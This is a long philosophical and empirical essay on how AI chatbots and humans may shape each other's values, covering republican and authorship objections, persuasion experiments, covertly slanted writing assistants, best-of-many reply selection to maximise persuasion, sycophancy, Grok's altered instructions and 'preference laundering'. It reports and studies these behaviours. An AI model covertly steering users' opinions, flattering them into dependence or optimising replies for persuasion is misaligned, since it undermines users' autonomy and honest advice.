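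Even a company with good motives could be open to a republican objection. Republicans, in the political philosophy sense, hold that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, whether or not that person uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The master may never interfere, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave depends on his goodwill.

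Even if the company behind the woman's chatbot sincerely wants to help its users, it could decide tonight that the chatbot should emphasize duty to parents more, or stop mentioning nursing homes. She could not prevent this and might never find out. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' preferences while appearing to serve them. A republican would object to a company's unchecked power to do this, even if the company never used it.

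Republicans therefore have a good answer to someone who says that AI has improved people's values, which is that users still depend just as much on the company's goodwill. Republicans can object on the same grounds to control of older media, as when a state decides what its citizens may print or one network dominates a country's television. The precedent argument does not count against their view, because they do not claim that AI is a special case.

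Republicans object to unchecked power, though, and people can check power without ending co-evolution. Republicans accept that a state may interfere in people's lives if citizens can contest what it does and force it to respect their interests. If users could see how a company had changed its chatbot, challenge the change and easily move to a rival, they would depend much less on the company's goodwill, but they and the chatbot could still influence each other. Carlsmith notes that oppressive relations like domination also require agents on both sides. If the values of several companies' models and millions of users changed together with nobody directing the change, it might be hard to say who was dominating whom.

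### Who writes human values

Some critics would find a loop that nobody steers more worrying, because their concern is authorship, the idea that a person's values should be her own work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as living by motives that a person takes as her own and that don't come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. The philosopher Jean Hampton, whom Callard quotes, used "self-authorship" to mean developing the traits and projects you want, not the ones other people would prefer you to want.

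The best-known argument about authorship is Jürgen Habermas's objection, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), to parents choosing their children's genes to give them particular talents. A girl who learned that her parents had designed her to be a musician might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, because their intentions would be built into her body. She could not argue with those intentions or undo their effect. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious diseases, because parents can assume that the future child would agree.

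Habermas's argument does not easily extend to chatbots, because he contrasted genetic design with upbringing. Parents who send their child to piano lessons also have plans for her, but she can answer back, give up the piano at fifteen and later form her own view of what they were trying to do. The woman's chatbot is much more like the piano lessons, since she can question its advice and reject it years later. On Habermas's reasoning, a chatbot's influence would be objectionable only in those loops where it started so early or became so pervasive that people could no longer revise what it had taught them.

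A critic who objects to the loop in itself has to go further and say that an AI's contribution is a defect even when people can revise it. Parents and friends also shape a person's values, so the critic can't object merely that the AI makes the user less than the sole author of her values. She has to say that human values, taken together, should be the work of human beings.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) explains why human participation in culture might matter. It treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But until now, all of them have needed people to carry them. Values that ruined a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which roughly limited how harmful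 values could become.

Printing presses and video cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture. Values might then spread because they are easy for AI systems to reproduce, whether or not they are good for people. Their early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say Sydney has done little harm. Sydney is also an imperfect example of culture spreading without people, since it became famous through people's fascination with it.

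Kulveit and colleagues object to AI-dominated culture mostly because of its results. They imagine a future in which human culture flourishes but becomes marginal, and compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples' artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer culture away from harmful ideologies, and that in the worst case culture would no longer benefit people at all. The forecast could also be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

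The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe is greatest when human values stop shaping AI. Influence would then run in only one direction, as with Lewis's Conditioners, and would no longer be co-evolution. The argument therefore gives people a reason to maintain a strong influence on AI.

A critic could set these predictions aside and keep only the principle that human values should be the work of human beings. On this principle, a value is defective if a machine helped to form it, even if the value is good and the person has endorsed it after reflection. Unlike the other accounts, this principle makes every case of human–AI value co-evolution objectionable, including Daniel's lessons with a chatbot. It is the strongest basis for calling the loop wrong in itself.

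The principle needs some defense, because markets, institutions and chance have changed human values without anyone intending the result. E. P. Thompson's *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967) describes how English people came to value punctuality. Factory owners used clocks, bells and fines to get workers to arrive on time. The first generation of workers learned from their employers that time was important, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. The owners wanted obedient workers, and nobody planned for workers to use the new value of time against their employers.

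Some influences on values are unplanned. A harsh climate may lead people to value thrift, and a serious illness may lead someone to care less about money. Carlsmith thinks it is sometimes wise to leave future values to such forces rather than let anyone shape them on purpose, partly because nature cannot dominate anybody. But he sees no reason to prefer this in principle, since nature also produced smallpox and dementia.

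The critic can answer that people took part in all of this. Thompson's workers adopted the value of time, argued about it and taught it to their children, even though none of them had designed it. On this version of the principle, people need not plan their values, but they do have to take part in how those values develop. But the woman took part too, since she read the advice, tried it on her father and recommended it to strangers. If human participation is enough to satisfy the principle, co-evolution often satisfies it.

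Skeptics can also point out that chatbots learn from human writing, so their advice about boundaries draws on therapists, columnists and people on forums who have quarreled with their own parents. The critic can fairly reply that human material is not the same as human authorship. A model can combine what people have written into advice that none of them gave, much as a ransom note can be made of letters cut from newspapers without any journalist having written it. Developers also decide which tendencies to strengthen.

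She still has to explain why human authorship matters so much, and the history of dogs makes that difficult. People have bred dogs for thousands of years for traits they liked, such as friendliness and loyalty, and living with dogs has probably affected what people like. Someone who grows up with a dog may come to value loyalty more, and then think highly of dogs because they are loyal. People then judge dogs by a standard that dogs helped to form. Some results are bad, such as breeds that struggle to breathe. But the mere fact that a nonhuman animal helped make people value loyalty doesn't seem regrettable.

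The critic could reply that dogs do not give moral advice. Perhaps it is wrong for something to tell people how to live if it has no life of its own and nothing to lose by being mistaken. Many people may find this persuasive, but it is an objection to moral advice from machines, including chatbots that never learn anything from their users. It would not apply to the algorithm that led Finley to jazz, which gave no advice. To condemn every loop, the critic has to return to the broader principle that only human beings should help to form human values, which would require her to object to the influence of dogs as well.

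## Do AI's scale and speed make its influence different in kind?

Someone can accept that print and television reshaped the standards people used to judge them and still think AI does this at such a scale or speed that the comparison fails. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues take roughly this view in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023). They grant that technology and society have always evolved together, citing the press, radio and television, and that librarians, friends and advertisers have always influenced what people choose. But they think AI recommenders, the systems that suggest posts, products, routes or answers, have magnified five features of this process.

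One feature is pervasiveness, since recommenders are now part of almost every online platform. The second is persuasiveness, because records of a person's past choices help a platform suggest things she will like. The third is traceability, which means that platforms record what they suggested and what each user then did. The fourth is speed, as recommenders respond instantly and developers can retrain them with little human oversight. The last is complexity, which comes from the enormous number of interactions between users and items.

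Pedreschi and colleagues call the resulting forms of co-evolution "unprecedented", but magnifying a feature only produces more of it. Traceability comes closest to being new. A publisher in 1800 knew how many copies of a novel he had sold, but not where a reader put it down or what she did next. But libraries have long kept loan records, and television networks measured their audiences. Traces matter mainly because companies use them to tailor suggestions to individuals and to retrain their models. Pervasiveness and speed are plainly matters of degree, so anyone who thinks they make AI's influence different in kind has to explain how more of the same influence could do that.

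### One adviser for everyone

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year before (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Both figures come from the companies themselves, and they cannot be added together because many people use both products.

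Other influences on values reach more people than AI does. Christianity has about 2.3 billion followers, and television has a larger audience than any chatbot. Most chatbot use also has little to do with values, and requests for personal guidance were a small share of the conversations that Anthropic examined.

The uniformity of advice matters more than the number of people it reaches. Suppose a town has a thousand advisers who each push their clients' views on what children owe their parents, some toward duty and others away from it. If the pushes are independent of each other and have a typical size of 1, they mostly cancel out, and the town's average view moves by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. If a single adviser with a bias of size 1 serves everyone, the average moves by 1, about thirty times as far.

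No client in the second town is pushed harder than a typical client in the first. But if a woman in the first town absorbs too harsh a view of her father's claims, some of her neighbors will lean the other way and may argue with her. In the second town, her neighbors have absorbed the same view, so they will repeat it if she asks them for a second opinion.

Human advisers are not really independent, though. The agony aunts of the 1950s shared many assumptions about marriage, and a reader who wrote to ten of them would have received similar advice from most. If ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' biases, the typical bias of the average over n advisers is

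√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a thousand advisers and a correlation of 0.25, this comes to about 0.5, so moving to a single adviser would only double the average bias. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much human advisers already agreed, which is hard to measure. Correlated biases also limit how much competition between chatbots can help. If rival companies train their models on much the same text, the models will tend to share biases, and ten chatbots may offer little more variety than two.

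People also don't absorb everything an adviser tells them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their judgment about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. People may hold their values more firmly than perceptual judgments like these. But if clients in both towns absorbed only a third of any bias, the single adviser would still move the average about thirty times as far as the thousand independent ones.

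A company can also change a chatbot's bias for everyone at once, as happened twice in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. In July, after Grok received new instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, it praised Hitler in public posts. xAI said those instructions were active for sixteen hours and that the underlying model had not changed.

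Changing a thousand human advisers in a similar way would have required persuading or replacing most of them, whereas a few sentences were enough to change Grok. But people noticed both changes within hours, partly because the answers were absurd and partly because Grok gave them in public. A slight bias in private conversations would be much harder to spot. There is no good evidence that either episode altered anyone's values.

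*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain how a lean of this kind could spread without persuading anyone. Each user in the model knows what she wants to write and decides how much effort to put into explaining it to an AI. Users with common tastes accept the AI's default, which is close enough to what they wanted. Those with more unusual tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes find it easier to write alone. On average, what users write with AI is closer to the typical taste than their own tastes are. Users whose tastes fall between the common and the very unusual lose the most of their own voice. If the AI leans in some direction, part of that lean remains in what users write even when they try to correct it.

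Castro and colleagues conclude that because few people build AI and many use it, an AI's bias can become a society's bias. There is some evidence that writing moves toward an AI's defaults. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research which found that Indian writers who worked with an AI described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. But the users in Castro and colleagues' model have fixed preferences, so only their writing becomes more alike. Their values would converge only if they came to believe what the AI helped them write.

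### Writing with an opinionated model

AI writing assistants can also influence the opinions people express. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their sentences. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone.

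Most participants had not simply let the assistant write for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without its suggestions and accepted only 11.5% whole. Their answers to a later survey question shifted too. Of those whose assistant favored social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticized social media shifted answers by a similar amount in the opposite direction. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it did not.

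Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant persuaded writers mainly with good arguments, because its influence was present from the first sentence and did not grow as they wrote. They suggest that people may partly infer their own views from what they find themselves writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that writers with an opinionated assistant spend less time retrieving ideas from memory and more time evaluating and developing the assistant's, which may also contribute to its influence.

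The result is especially relevant to circularity because the participants were judging a medium. An assistant with a favorable slant on AI might improve people's opinion of AI while helping them write about it, though Jakesch and colleagues did not test this.

In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published two follow-up experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that, in the first experiment, an assistant favoring standardized tests in education moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing moved less. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' views weeks beforehand on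 the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms, and again found a shift toward the assistant's side.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither step reduced the effect. This is perhaps the most troubling result for critics of AI, because disclosure is an obvious remedy for hidden influence. If a bias sways people just as much when they know about it, a notice on the screen gives them little power to correct it.

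Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says that many people using one biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That would require a model with a consistent slant, and in both projects the researchers deliberately built in a strong one. Ordinary products may be less slanted, or slanted differently on different subjects. Both projects also measured opinions on single issues soon after the writing, and they share several authors, so independent researchers have yet to confirm some of the details. The projects are good evidence that a shared writing tool can move many people's opinions in the same direction, but it is still unclear whether it can move their values.

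### Uniform media before AI

Skeptics can reply that something close to a single adviser for everyone has existed before. Until 1955 the BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster, and every viewer saw the same programs. For centuries most Christians in western Europe learned right and wrong from one scripture and one church.

Scripture was less uniform in practice than it looks. Thousands of priests explained it in their own ways, and Protestants who read it for themselves soon disagreed and split into rival churches. A chatbot supplies the interpretation along with the text, and the same model that tells the woman with the ageing father what "honor thy father" requires of her also answers her neighbor. But its answers vary with who is asking and how. A chatbot that flatters people may tell the woman that she does too much for her father and tell her brother that he does enough. The same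 tendency to flatter would then push them toward opposite views of who should do more.

The BBC is a better precedent, but its programs were public. A critic could complain about a broadcast that her neighbors had also seen, whereas most people never see each other's conversations with a chatbot. In 1951 Selwyn Lloyd, a Conservative member of a government committee on broadcasting, dissented from his colleagues' support for the BBC's monopoly, partly because he thought it gave one organization too much power. Parliament then created a commercial rival, which began broadcasting in 1955.

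The skeptic is right that uniformity is not unique to AI, but the example does little to make it seem harmless. Lloyd objected to uniformity in an older medium, as critics now do with chatbots, and neither objection depends on the medium being new in kind. His remedy was competition, which did not address circularity, since the new channel must also have shaped its viewers' ideas of good television.

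### How fast people adopt a medium, and how fast they change

Print spread slowly. Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s, and by 1500 around 250 European towns had presses, but most people could not read. The historian David Cressy found that in the early 1640s about 70% of men in England could not sign their names.

Television spread far faster in rich countries. In the United States, the share of households with a set rose from 9% in 1950 to 87% in 1960. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. By OpenAI's own figures, it grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called Gemini's growth the fastest of any product in the company's history, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push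 Is Lifting Search*.

Chatbots gained a billion regular users in four years, which no earlier medium had done. It helped that most of those users already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection, while Americans in 1950 had to buy a television. As a share of its potential audience, American television in the 1950s spread faster than ChatGPT has spread worldwide. If speed of adoption made a medium different in kind, television would have been different in kind from print.

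A better reason to worry about pace is that people need someone who still holds the older standard to notice that it has shifted. When Trithemius defended the work of scribes, many monks still copied books by hand and could understand why he cared. If everyone had adopted the printer's view of books within five years, he might have had no audience.

Older standards might last for decades, giving anyone who wanted to object time to do so. Suppose that people never change their values, and that each year a random 2% of the population dies and is replaced by young people who adopt the new standard. The share who hold the older standard after t years is 0.98 to the power t, which falls to half after about 34 years. If the oldest always died first, half would be gone after 25 years. With random deaths, 92% of the people who formed their values before ChatGPT would still be alive four years after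 its launch.

The result changes a great deal if people who already hold the older standard also switch. The table assumes that some of them switch each year and nobody switches back.

| Share of remaining holders who switch each year | Time until half the population holds the older standard | Share still holding it after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 34 years | 82% |
| 5% | about 10 years | 49% |
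| 10% | about 5.5 years | 28% |

A minority can change a society's standards. Opponents of slavery in Britain began as a small minority and still changed the law, so 28% would be enough if they were willing to speak up and others were willing to listen. Books also preserve older standards after everyone who held them has died. But as Socrates complained in the *Phaedrus*, a book cannot answer questions, so Trithemius cannot reply to a reader who finds him quaint.

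The table also shows why people can adopt a technology quickly without changing their values quickly. A billion people could start using chatbots in four years while almost none of them switched standards. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey analyzed 183 attitudes and behaviors among Americans whom the General Social Survey had interviewed repeatedly over four years. Most of the changes they saw were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues. Kiley and Vaisey think these results support the view that people's outlooks settle early better than the view that people keep updating them.

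A large shift in values can happen within a generation and still leave time for objections. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. Deaths and births could explain that rise only if nearly everyone who died had opposed legal recognition and nearly everyone who came of age supported it, so many people must have changed their minds. They did so after decades of campaigning, lawsuits and conversations with gay friends and relatives, and opponents were able to make their case throughout.

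The evidence on AI covers only weeks. Teng and colleagues followed their participants for two weeks after the conversations, and Gauthier and colleagues kept people on an assigned feed for about seven weeks. Williams-Ceci's team measured attitudes weeks before the writing task but did not find out whether the change lasted. Pedreschi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most data on recommenders record what users chose but not what the system had suggested beforehand. They called for studies that follow suggestions, reactions and retraining through repeated rounds. Until researchers have followed people's values for several years, nobody can say which row of the table is nearest to the truth, or whether chatbots have moved the population down the table at all.

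### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Increasing the scale of an influence can change the kind of effect it has. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of city traffic in which navigation apps could increase travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold. A shortcut saves time for the first few drivers who take it, but it becomes congested if an app sends most of the city's drivers down it. The same advice works only while enough other drivers take a different route.

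Influence on values could have a similar threshold. When a bias affects only some people, others can point it out. If it affects nearly everyone before anyone has examined it, there may be nobody left who can recognize it, and people who would once have corrected the error will defend it. Losing the ability to correct mistakes is the best candidate for a difference in kind. This loss does not depend on the number of users alone. A billion people using a hundred independent chatbots could be further from the threshold than ten million who all consulted the same chatbot and nobody else.

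Finding a bias takes fewer people than correcting it. Researchers could detect a large shift by comparing a few thousand chatbot users with a few thousand similar people who had never used one. Even 1% of the world's population would be about 80 million non-users. But non-users may be older, poorer or more religious than users, which would make the comparison difficult. They also read what users write and take advice that friends got from a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), so unaffected people may become scarce well before everyone is a user. If researchers did find a shift, someone would still have to persuade the majority that it was a mistake, and the majority would judge that by standards the shift had altered.

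People still seem able to detect AI's influence. Users noticed crude changes to Grok within hours, and Jakesch and Williams-Ceci found subtler effects by comparing people who wrote with AI to people who wrote alone. Most adults also formed values before they used chatbots and can check a chatbot's answers against them. That protection will be weaker by the early 2040s, when children now learning to read with a chatbot will be adults.

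The history of print is also less reassuring when the new medium is fast and uniform. Print spread over centuries, through thousands of rival presses that nobody could instruct all at once. If its circularity did little harm, this may be partly because people had enough time and variety to catch its mistakes. Kagan's point about cults and conservatories suggests that the same circularity might do more damage where people have neither. That is a reason to want slower change and more independent sources of advice, but not to object to the loop in itself, because a thousand independent chatbots that changed people's values over several generations would still be part of such a loop.

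## Does personal conversation make AI's influence different in kind?

Someone who accepts that AI's reach and speed have precedents might still argue that nothing before it combined such wide reach with private, individual advice. A medieval priest hearing confession could fit his advice to each person, but he advised only his own parish. A television network could reach a whole country, but it told everyone the same thing, and its critics could watch the same programs. A chatbot can advise hundreds of millions of people individually, in conversations its critics don't hear.

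Confession complicates that argument. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council required all Catholics old enough to know right from wrong to confess to a priest at least once a year. For centuries afterwards, millions of people had private conversations about their conduct with representatives of a single institution. Priests could consult manuals on what to ask, and church law forbade them to reveal what they heard. Penitents presumably judged the Church partly by standards they had learned in confession. But most people confessed rarely, and thousands of priests heard them, whereas chatbot users can consult the same model several times a day.

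The argument also groups together several features of personal conversation that may not matter equally. A chatbot may know facts about a user before they start talking, it responds to what she says, and she may come to treat it as a friend. Usually nobody else sees the conversation.

### Knowing the user

Personalization means fitting a system's output to what it knows about one user. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested its effect by having 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes debating either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement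 with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

GPT-4 with the personal facts was the most persuasive opponent. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without the facts. When one of these two opponents was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people, and the facts did not help human debaters.

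The article originally concluded that personal facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues report that they had miscalculated and that the effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by about 49%, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

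A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalization made AI more persuasive, but only slightly. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with models that tried to persuade them. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and stated reasons for it. In others, they also used facts such as age, gender and party to train the model or select its replies. On average, personalization moved people's opinions a further 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalization added as much as one point.

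Other changes made more difference. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after pretraining were 3.5 points apart. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that relied on personal information in a debate changed people's opinions less than a fixed written argument did, though a system that combined personal information with statistics changed them more than either.

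These results weaken the popular fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their profiles. However, they measure only the effect of giving a model personal information in advance. Even a model without a profile could respond to what participants wrote. The woman with the ageing father would probably mention his health, her job and her brother within a few messages, giving her chatbot more relevant information than her age and party would. A chatbot that stores two years of her conversations would have far more, and none of these experiments tested anything like that.

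### Responding to the user

Conversation itself does seem to matter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a model. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its written message, and conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Talking added about three points, roughly seven times as much as personalization. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants also received much more material than a 200-word message could contain.

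The best-known early evidence for responsive persuasion comes from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. People's belief weakened, and the effect was still there two months later. A leaflet could not have answered each person's reasons so easily, because two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. Costello and other colleagues have since reported that models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

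Researchers anticipated some of this before they could test it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists several advantages an AI might have over human persuaders. For example, it never gets tired, it can draw on its conversations with everyone else, and it can draft many replies and choose the one most likely to persuade.

The 2025 experiments tested that last idea. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, given the conversation so far. The persuading model then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the second model chose one. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models, but only about 0.6 on average for commercial ones. It also made the open models slightly less accurate.

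### AI against expert persuaders

If personal conversation gave AI a new kind of power, AI should be able to do something that skilled people cannot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. The experts among them included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

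Participants discussed a UK policy issue by text for about 14 minutes with a person or a model, without knowing which. The table shows how far each group of conversation partners moved participants' opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group who chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
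| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

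AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models' conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

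The finding is alarming for anyone who worries about elections, but it is weak evidence that AI's influence differs in kind. At human speed, these models persuaded people about as well as a very good debater does, and there was no sign that they had found an intimate route into people's minds that debaters lack. AI's novelty is more its scale, since no expert debater could argue with a hundred million people in one evening.

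Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to their listeners, and they note that AI's advantage may not hold over people the listener already knows and trusts. The woman's brother may know less than a chatbot about caring for old people and still influence her more, because she has known him all her life.

### How long the effects last

Effects on opinion fade, but not completely. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the change that GPT-4o had produced remained after a month. In the 2026 study, which has the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers checked after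 about four and a half months.

Those participants had at most a few conversations, usually on different issues, whereas regular users may return to the same subject for years. Suppose each conversation moves a user's opinion 10 points and 40% of the movement is left a month later. If she has one such conversation a month, the amount left just before the next one settles at

10 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 6.7 points

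If she has one a week and her opinion drifts back at the same rate, the figure is nearly 39. That is hard to believe, because the tenth conversation on a subject is unlikely to move anyone as far as the first. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot always pushes the same way, as researchers instruct models to do in experiments. But it suggests that repeated conversations could have a much larger effect than any single one, and nobody has measured that effect yet.

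### Becoming a friend

A friend can influence someone's values without trying to persuade her. She may want his approval, copy his way of talking, or spend her evenings with him instead of with other people. In *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argue that relationships with chatbots could work the same way. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean how well an AI system behaves within the relationship that it and its user create. They point out that in a lasting relationship the user's preferences change, partly because of the system.

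They are particularly concerned that a system could earn approval by changing what its user wants. The man whose friends moved away might come to prefer company that is always available and never in a bad mood. His chatbot would then suit him better than his friends had, even though it had not improved. This is the same circle on the scale of one person and one chatbot. Their argument is conceptual and does not show how often this happens.

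Researchers have studied flattery more closely than any other part of such relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked people to discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship with the other person, than those whose chatbot did not. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

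This is closer to a change of values than most results on persuasion are. Flattery may push the woman and her brother toward opposite opinions about their father's care, but it leads both of them to give their own side of a quarrel more weight. A survey about who should look after him would show that the chatbot had divided the family, but might miss this shared change. So far, though, the evidence concerns particular conflicts, and people who feel justified in one quarrel have not necessarily become more self-centered.

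In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on possible long-term effects. They describe people who find human relationships more of an effort after spending time with an AI companion that makes no demands, and they warn that users may absorb a system's worldview along with its answers. But they also cite evidence that practicing a difficult conversation with an AI can make someone more confident about having it with a person, and that AI companions may reduce loneliness among people who already have a moderate number of friends. Denton and colleagues think developers miss the long-term harms because they train models on what users like at the time.

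### When people ask to be told what is right

Experiments do not show how often people let chatbots make moral judgments for them in ordinary life. The best estimate so far comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations in which users handed moral judgments to Claude, which could let its values override their own. In mild cases, users occasionally asked for Claude's opinion about values but kept the final say. Moderate cases included users who regularly asked it to judge them, for example by asking whether they were good people. In severe cases, users gave up moral judgment more or less entirely, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

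According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild by this measure, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe. These rates are per conversation, not per person, so someone who had five conversations a day at the average rate would have about nine moderate ones a year. Users differ a lot, and people who use Claude only to write software may never have one. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one of three problems (distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions) in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

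In the worrying conversations, users typically asked Claude whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude told them, sometimes calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and they seldom objected. These conversations rarely looked like propaganda, because the users had come to hear a judgment. Anthropic emphasizes that these users were giving up their own judgment voluntarily, and that reducing flattery would not be enough to prevent it.

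The figures measure how often harm was possible, not how often it occurred. Sharma and colleagues found no case in their main sample where a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that conflicted with their own values. That is only slightly reassuring, because they saw each conversation in isolation and could identify such a case only if the user expressed regret in it. A user whose standards had changed would feel no regret. Another limitation is that another Claude model rated the conversations, although its ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers.

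Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot tell whether the model's behavior or the users' behavior changed. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with a machine.

### From opinions to values

Nearly all of this research measures opinions on single questions, mostly within hours or weeks. Even when researchers study personal decisions, they tend to reduce them to one statement. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants supplied a decision they were facing, and GPT-4.1 turned it into a proposition such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." A participant who comes to agree may have changed her values and now care more about peace of mind than about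 money, or she may just as easily have learned that her savings will last longer than she thought.

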